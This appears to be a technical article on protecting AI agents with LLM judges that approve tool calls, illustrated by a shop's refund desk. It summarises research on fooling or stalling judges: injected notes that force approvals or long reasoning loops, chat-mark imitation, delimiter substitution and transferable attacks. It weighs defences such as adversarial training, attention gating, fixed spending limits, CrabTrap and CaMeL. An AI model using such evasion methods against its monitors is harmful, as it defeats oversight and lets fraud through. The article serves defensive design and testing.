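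Failing closed is usually the better choice for a refund, because the shop can pay an honest customer later but may never recover money from a thief. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which is designed for robots controlled by language models, proposes a compromise for actions that cannot wait. Its gate rejects ordinary actions if a check fails, but the operator approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. These need their own strict conditions, or an attacker could try to trigger them. The paper also warns against software that fails open by accident, carrying out the model's raw command because the gate has crashed.

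Claude Code and Codex both block an action when the judge returns no verdict, but they tell the agent that a missing verdict is different from a denial. According to OpenAI, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, when Anthropic's servers do the review, Claude Code tells the agent whether a retry could help and stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If text inside the call stalled the judge, an identical retry will probably stall it again, and each attempt takes up more of the judge's time.

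The same guide describes how the classifier can fail to return a verdict even without long reasoning. A separate safety filter sometimes refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action, and retrying does not help because the offending content is still there. Anthropic presents this as an error to recover from, for example by starting a new conversation. An attacker might be able to cause it deliberately by getting text into the part of the conversation that the classifier reads, but there is no published test of this.

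### Filters and stronger judges

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether an injection filter would catch their text before the judge read it. The filter, made by ProtectAI, rated the text less than 0.1% likely to be an injection, and rated familiar injections 100% likely. This is unsurprising, since the text is fluent and looks like safety analysis. They argue that filters for strange wording or forbidden keywords would also fail, but they report no test of those.

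Their third suggestion was a more capable judge. They say stronger reasoning models produce longer loops because they follow the false template more faithfully, but they report no separate measurements of this. Their BrowserGym results suggest the opposite. The same text slowed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of 6.9 and GPT-4o-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, by a factor of 27.6. It slowed Qwen3.5-9B, the model they had used to prepare the text, by a factor of only 2.8. An operator can't predict from a model's general ability how much an attacker could slow it down.

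### Shorter verdicts

A judge that answers with one token has no written reasoning for an attacker to prolong. This is an inference from how such a judge works, since Zhou and colleagues did not test one. The judge still has to read the note, so a very long one would slow it somewhat. The shop can prevent that by enforcing a character limit in ordinary code.

It is unclear whether the shop loses much accuracy by giving up the reasoning. The reasoning stage in Anthropic's classifier removed most false denials but increased false allows. The two stages also had different instructions about how cautious to be, which may explain part of the drop in false denials.

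Studies of content moderation found little benefit from long reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text, and longer reasoning was no more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier without reasoning matched much larger reasoning guards at about a hundredth of the cost, but notes that the tests may have been too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. Approving a refund also requires more weighing of evidence than moderation usually does.

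A two-stage judge like Claude Code's reasons only about calls that its first stage flags. As an illustration, suppose the first stage takes 0.5 seconds, the second normally takes 5, and hostile text makes the second take 27 times as long. If the text doesn't affect the first stage, which flags 8.5% of legitimate calls, the average check takes about 12 seconds. If the text also makes the first stage flag every call that contains it, the average is about 135 seconds, roughly the same as for a judge that always reasons. The two-stage design protects ordinary calls from delay better than it protects calls an attacker has targeted. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a two-stage judge.

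Codex's reviewer looks more exposed because it reasons about every request it receives and can read tool outputs. But it uses a low reasoning setting, and the sandbox keeps most actions from reaching it. No published test measures how much hostile text can slow it down.

The shop could also keep some reasoning but limit its length. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards trained to reason in a single sentence did well enough for safety classification. Such training makes a long answer unlikely but not impossible, and TS-Guard-8B looped even though its developers had trained it as a guard. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model takes six reasoning steps without writing them out. It needed 0.34 seconds per query, compared with 4.4 seconds for a guard that wrote out its reasoning, and came close to that guard's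 accuracy on moderation. Because the software sets the number of steps, hostile text should not be able to add more, though it could still mislead the model within those six.

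## What limits the damage when the judge is wrong?

Suppose an attacker has found a note that gets the judge to allow a 400-euro refund for a 40-euro kettle. The shop can try to make such notes rarer by training the judge or adding a second judge. It can also change the refund tool so that the shop loses less money when the judge is wrong.

### Training the judge on attacks

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on the strings that had misled them, using 10,000 examples for each judge. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the examples and "no" for the other half, which included the hostile strings, either alone or inside plausible wrong solutions. The training strings came from models in the judge's own family, and the test strings came from other families.

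| Judge | Wrong approvals before training | Strings sampled as found | Nine kinds of string, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Training on the attack strings as they were found solved the problem for Qwen3-30B but did not help Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge derives from a Llama model, and 44% of the strings found on Llama models imitated the marks that separate turns in a chat, so the training mostly taught it about those marks. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight in training reduced the rate at which strings fooled Omni-Judge to 10.0%, and to 12.3% on 3,954 strings from a new search.

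Adding more strings did not always help. Omni-Judge's rate was 4.0% with ten strings spread across the nine kinds, but 99.9% with fifty, because most of the added strings belonged to just two kinds. Five strings gave the lowest rate, 1.3%, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

Discarding suspicious-looking strings, by contrast, protected Omni-Judge almost completely but barely helped Qwen3-30B. The strings that worked on Omni-Judge mostly depended on chat marks, which a filter can safely remove because an honest refund note has no reason to contain them. Qwen3-30B, however, gave its approval in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the set of questions, when a single everyday word replaced the answer. A shop can't filter out everyday words because honest refund notes contain them too.

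Li and colleagues also searched for new strings that worked on the trained judges and found none. This is decent evidence for Qwen3-30B, where they tried 807 candidates. The evidence is weak for Omni-Judge, where they tried 50, because the same search had found almost nothing usable before training. All these tests used the easier setting, in which a string replaces the whole answer.

### Separating instructions from data

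A more general approach trains a model to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. Chat models receive input as a series of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user". StruQ, an early method, adds a role for untrusted data and trains the model to follow only the instructions outside it. For each input that contains an injection, *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer a response that answers the user over one that obeys the injection. StruQ could reach lower attack rates only by making the model drastically less useful. Both methods protected better against injections at the end of the data, where the training examples had put them, than at the start.

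*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which Nasr and colleagues later broke with adaptive attacks, applies the same idea to larger models and agents. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, compared it with their own method, SecPO, on AgentDojo. They used the benchmark's fixed attacks and then, on 80 cases, let an attacker revise each injection up to 800 times:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | Up to 800 adaptive attempts |
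|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's protection almost disappeared under the adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues blame its weak training attacks and its training objective, which keeps the model close to the undefended model's behaviour *on poisoned inputs*, although that is the behaviour the training should remove. SecPO uses a different target:

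$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{poisoned}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

π stands for the probabilities a model gives to its possible responses. The defended model should respond to a poisoned input the way the undefended model responds to the same input without the injection. The trainers can compute this target because they made each poisoned input from a clean one. They also trained on much stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

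The 8.8% is 7 of 80 cases, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. Chen and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning, so a judge that writes out its reasoning might behave differently. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a related method that also trains the reasoning.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change how the model reads instead. A language model has many *attention heads*, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the next one. The method gives each head a learned gate *g* between 0 and 1 for each source of text:

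$$a_j = \frac{g_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i g_i\,e^{s_i}}.$$

Here *s* is the head's normal score for a token and *a* is the attention the token gets. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores and the gates are 1 and 0.1, the trusted token gets 91% of the attention instead of 50%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the untrusted text for facts. An attack trained by trial and error succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% of the time with SecAlign's training, and 10% of the time with the gates.

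A Llama model with SecAlign's training also fell from 94% to 2% on a set of mathematics problems when the prompt contained one worked example. With the gates, the same model scored 93%. Operators often put worked examples in a judge's instructions, so they need to check that the hardened model can still use them.

The results for SecPO and the gates are self-reported, and Meta-SecAlign's early results also looked good. These defences also teach a model to disregard only *instructions* in a customer's note, not forged evidence such as a fake approval from a manager. In principle, a shop could adapt SecPO's target by training the judge to give the same verdict on a refund call with and without the forged approval, but nobody appears to have tested this.

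All of this requires access to the model's weights. As *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out, that makes StruQ hard to use with a model that a company rents through an API.

### What escaping and delimiters can do

A shop that rents its judge can still control how it formats the call. It can use *delimiters* to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, and it can *escape* characters such as quotation marks so that software treats them as part of the text. If the shop sends the call as structured data and escapes the note, a customer cannot close the note early and add a real field for a manager's approval. Similarly, a well-written library prevents text in a data message from turning into a system message.

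Escaping the customer's text takes little work and fixes a real vulnerability in how software parses it, but the judge still reads the words. A sentence that imitates an approval field looks much the same to the judge whether or not its quotation marks are escaped, and a false statement is just as believable. Removing exact copies of the delimiters doesn't solve this either. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that replaces the reserved delimiters with the ordinary tokens whose representations in the model are most similar.

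### Two judges instead of one

Suppose the shop runs two judges and issues a refund only if both allow it. Let *m* be each judge's false-allow rate and *d* its false-denial rate. If the judges make their mistakes independently, then

$$\text{false allows} = m_1 m_2, \qquad \text{false denials} = 1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2).$$

With illustrative rates of 10% for false allows and 2% for false denials, this gives:

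| Arrangement | False allows | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 2% |
| Two judges, both must allow | 1% | 4.0% |
| Three judges, all must allow | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three judges, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.1% |

For a shop with 200 honest refund requests a day, requiring all three judges to approve each refund raises the number of customers wrongly denied from 4 to about 12. The calculation assumes that the judges make errors independently, which is the only reason a majority vote seems to reduce both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals.

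The independence of two models' errors is a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the text. Shilov and colleagues trained an attack on GPT-5.6 Luna and then tried it on other models. It succeeded 36% of the time against Luna and 76% against Llama-3.3-70B, a different company's model. If both rates cover the same texts, at least 12% of the texts succeeded against both models, because the two rates add up to 112%. The fixed attacks in the same benchmark had succeeded 0% of the time against Luna and 16% against Llama. Assuming independence and multiplying those rates would have given a predicted rate of 0% for success against both.

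Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. An attack trained on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% of the time on that model and 1% on Luna, while the attack trained on Luna succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker therefore does best to practise on the stronger model, and a team that picks two judges from different companies may get less independence than it expects. Training also mattered within a model family. An attack trained on plain Llama succeeded 99% of the time on that model but only 4% of the time on Llama with SecAlign's training. These models were acting as agents, and there is no equivalent table for judges of tool calls.

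Requiring both judges to allow a call never lets through more harmful calls than the better judge would alone, but it blocks at least as many legitimate refunds as the stricter judge would. Asking the same judge three times adds little protection, because at low temperature it will usually repeat its mistake.

Giving the judges different inputs may help more than using models from different companies. One judge could read the note, while the other sees only the policy, the amount and the order record. This applies the input stripping described earlier to one judge, so a persuasive note can't mislead both.

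### Limits that don't depend on a verdict

The surest way to prevent a 400-euro refund for a 40-euro kettle is to remove the amount from the tool call. The agent then supplies only an order number and a reason from a short list, both *typed parameters*, which accept only values of a fixed kind. Ordinary code looks up the price, subtracts earlier refunds on the order, and pays the rest. No wording in the customer's message can raise the sum, because the tool does not accept an amount.

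| Limit | At the refund desk | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typed parameters | Code takes the amount from the order record | A full refund for an undamaged kettle |
| Recipient allowlist | Money goes only to the card that paid | The dishonest customer paid with that card |
| Spending cap | At most 200 euros per customer per month | Small claims from many accounts |
| Network allowlist | The agent can reach only the order database and the refund service | Misuse of the refund service itself |
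| Sandbox | The agent cannot read the payment provider's password | Harmful calls through permitted tools |

The caps matter most when the judge fails completely. Suppose a thief has 20 orders for 40-euro kettles and makes one false claim on each, asking for 400 euros where the tool allows it.

| Limits in force | Expected loss if the judge misses 10% | Loss if it misses everything |
|---|---|---|
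| None | 800 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Price paid per order | 80 euros | 800 euros |
| Price paid per order, and 200 euros per customer | 79 euros | 200 euros |

The per-customer cap saves about one euro when the judge performs as measured, but 600 euros once the thief has a note that always fools it. A single cap for the whole shop would be riskier, because a thief could use it up and leave honest customers without refunds until the next day.

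Fixed limits also stop legitimate actions. If the cracked kettle leaks and ruins a worktop, the customer may be owed far more than 40 euros, and the tool cannot pay it. A bundle bought with a voucher may have no clear price per item. Staff have to handle these cases, and somebody has to update the code when the shop adds a currency or changes its returns policy.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, measured how often a defence interrupted harmless tool calls by an agent with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. The defence combined a filter on incoming text with fixed rules that allowed each call, blocked it or sent it to a person. It interrupted 9 of 899 harmless calls (1.00%) and stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. That was at most about 50 attacks, because only 11% to 30% of the 169 tested worked on the undefended agents, depending on the model.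 Zhao and colleagues had tailored the defence to those attacks and warn against treating the result as a general safety claim.

### CrabTrap: fixed rules first, then a judge

*CrabTrap* describes an open-source program that Brex, a financial company, built for its own agents. The program intercepts every web request an agent makes and first compares the request's address and type with fixed rules. Rules that deny always override rules that allow. If no rule matches, a language model reads the request and a written policy, then returns a verdict with a reason. In one deployment, the model had to judge fewer than 3% of requests.

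At the refund desk, the shop could allow all requests to the order database and deny every unknown address. It should not add a rule that allows all requests to the refund service. The fixed rules check only the address, not the contents, so a 400-euro refund would pass as easily as a 40-euro one, without going through the judge. The refund service needs to check the amount itself.

Brex escapes each request before the judge reads it and claims that this "prevents prompt injection". It gives no measured rate, and the limits of escaping described above still apply. The program also cuts long requests to 16 kilobytes and tells the judge when it has done so. This stops an attacker from flooding the judge with text, but the judge then approves something it has read only in part. A shop could instead reject a refund call of that length.

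CrabTrap can reduce the work of maintaining its policies. It drafts a policy from the agent's past traffic and can replay old requests to show which verdicts a new policy would change. Brex reports, without giving a figure, that the drafts matched human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests kept for testing. A drafted policy could permit bad behaviour from the agent's past, so somebody still has to read it.

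### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces rules about where data comes from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A *privileged* model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

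At the refund desk, the trusted request is the shop's standing instruction to handle complaints. The program might fetch the message, have the quarantined model extract the order number and the complaint, look up the price, and call the refund tool. If the customer demands 400 euros in the message, the quarantined model may well extract 400. But the software labels that number as coming from the customer, and the shop can use a rule to block any payment whose amount came from a customer. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule of this kind, which bars untrusted data from setting either the recipient or the amount of a payment.

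A customer who falsely reports a cracked kettle can still get a 40-euro refund, because the program has to act on what the customer reports. Code can limit which values the customer controls, but it cannot check whether the kettle is broken.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. That result may overstate how useful CaMeL is. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely, which favours designs that keep outside text away from planning. Such designs would hinder an agent more if it must follow a project's configuration file or choose its next step from what it finds. The researchers tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined strong protection, high usefulness and low delay. Those that controlled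 execution cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before anything runs and, if the program breaks a rule, has the model repair it. The extension may reject some safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

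### Why keep a judge at all?

Fixed rules cannot settle questions of intent, such as what a programmer meant by "clean up old branches". A rule can only forbid all deletions on the shared server or allow them all. Fixed rules also cannot settle a complaint that fits none of the listed reasons.

Strict rules with no judge also send every exception to a person, which leads to the careless approvals and broad exemptions described earlier. Trębacz and colleagues add that some Codex users switched to a mode with no sandbox. One user's settings always allowed a command that started another Codex session with its protections off. With Auto-review, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often. A judge that misses a tenth of harmful actions can therefore be safer in practice than a strict rule that users turn off.

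Trębacz and colleagues do not expect judges of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. The shop should therefore set fixed limits to protect anything it must not lose, and use the judge for decisions within those limits.

### Testing the judge as deployed

An operator needs to measure false approvals, false denials and delay in the same test, because a change that improves one can worsen another. For example, the version of Omni-Judge trained on five strings would have looked best to anyone who counted only false approvals.

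The test has to use the exact configuration that will run, including the agent, model version, instructions, temperature, approval threshold and fixed limits. It also needs the same time and token limits, retry rules and circuit breaker, because these determine what happens after a denial or a missing verdict. Staff should label the test calls as legitimate or harmful before they see the judge's verdicts. The shop then runs the calls under four conditions and records all three measures each time.

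| Condition | Calls the attacker targets | What to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | The ordinary rate of each error, and the normal delay |
| Attack aimed at approval | Harmful refunds | False allows, and the money actually paid out |
| Attack aimed at denial | Honest refunds | False denials, and how often the circuit breaker stops the agent |
| Attack aimed at delay | Honest refunds | The slowest 1% of checks, missing verdicts, and waiting time for other customers |

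Test attacks should start where a real attacker would, in a customer's message or a product review, so that the agent can copy or rewrite the text. Testers should also attack the judge directly, to see what would happen if the agent offered no protection.

Testers need to revise their attacks after seeing how the system responds, and report the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 800 attempts. A single rate doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed, as Meta-SecAlign's 2.2% and 78.8% illustrate. Developing an attack on some refunds and testing it on others shows whether a thief could prepare one text in advance. Testers should also try attacks developed on other models. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attack directly on the gated GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded 3% of the time, but an attack trained on the SecAlign version succeeded against the gated model 10% of the time. They think the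 direct attack had too few early successes to learn from.

Successful attacks are also easy to miscount. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that a benchmark's official rule, which searches for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. At the refund desk, payment records are a better measure of success than any text the models produce.

The number of cases limits what the test can show. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent cases, the attacks' true success rate could still be about 1%. The shop needs about 1,500 legitimate calls to measure a false-denial rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. Repeated runs of the same refund count as one case.

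The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the policy or the tools. Replaying old traffic, as CrabTrap does, is an easy way to find new false denials. But it can't show how the new version responds to an attacker who adapts to it, so the testers also have to attack the new version again.
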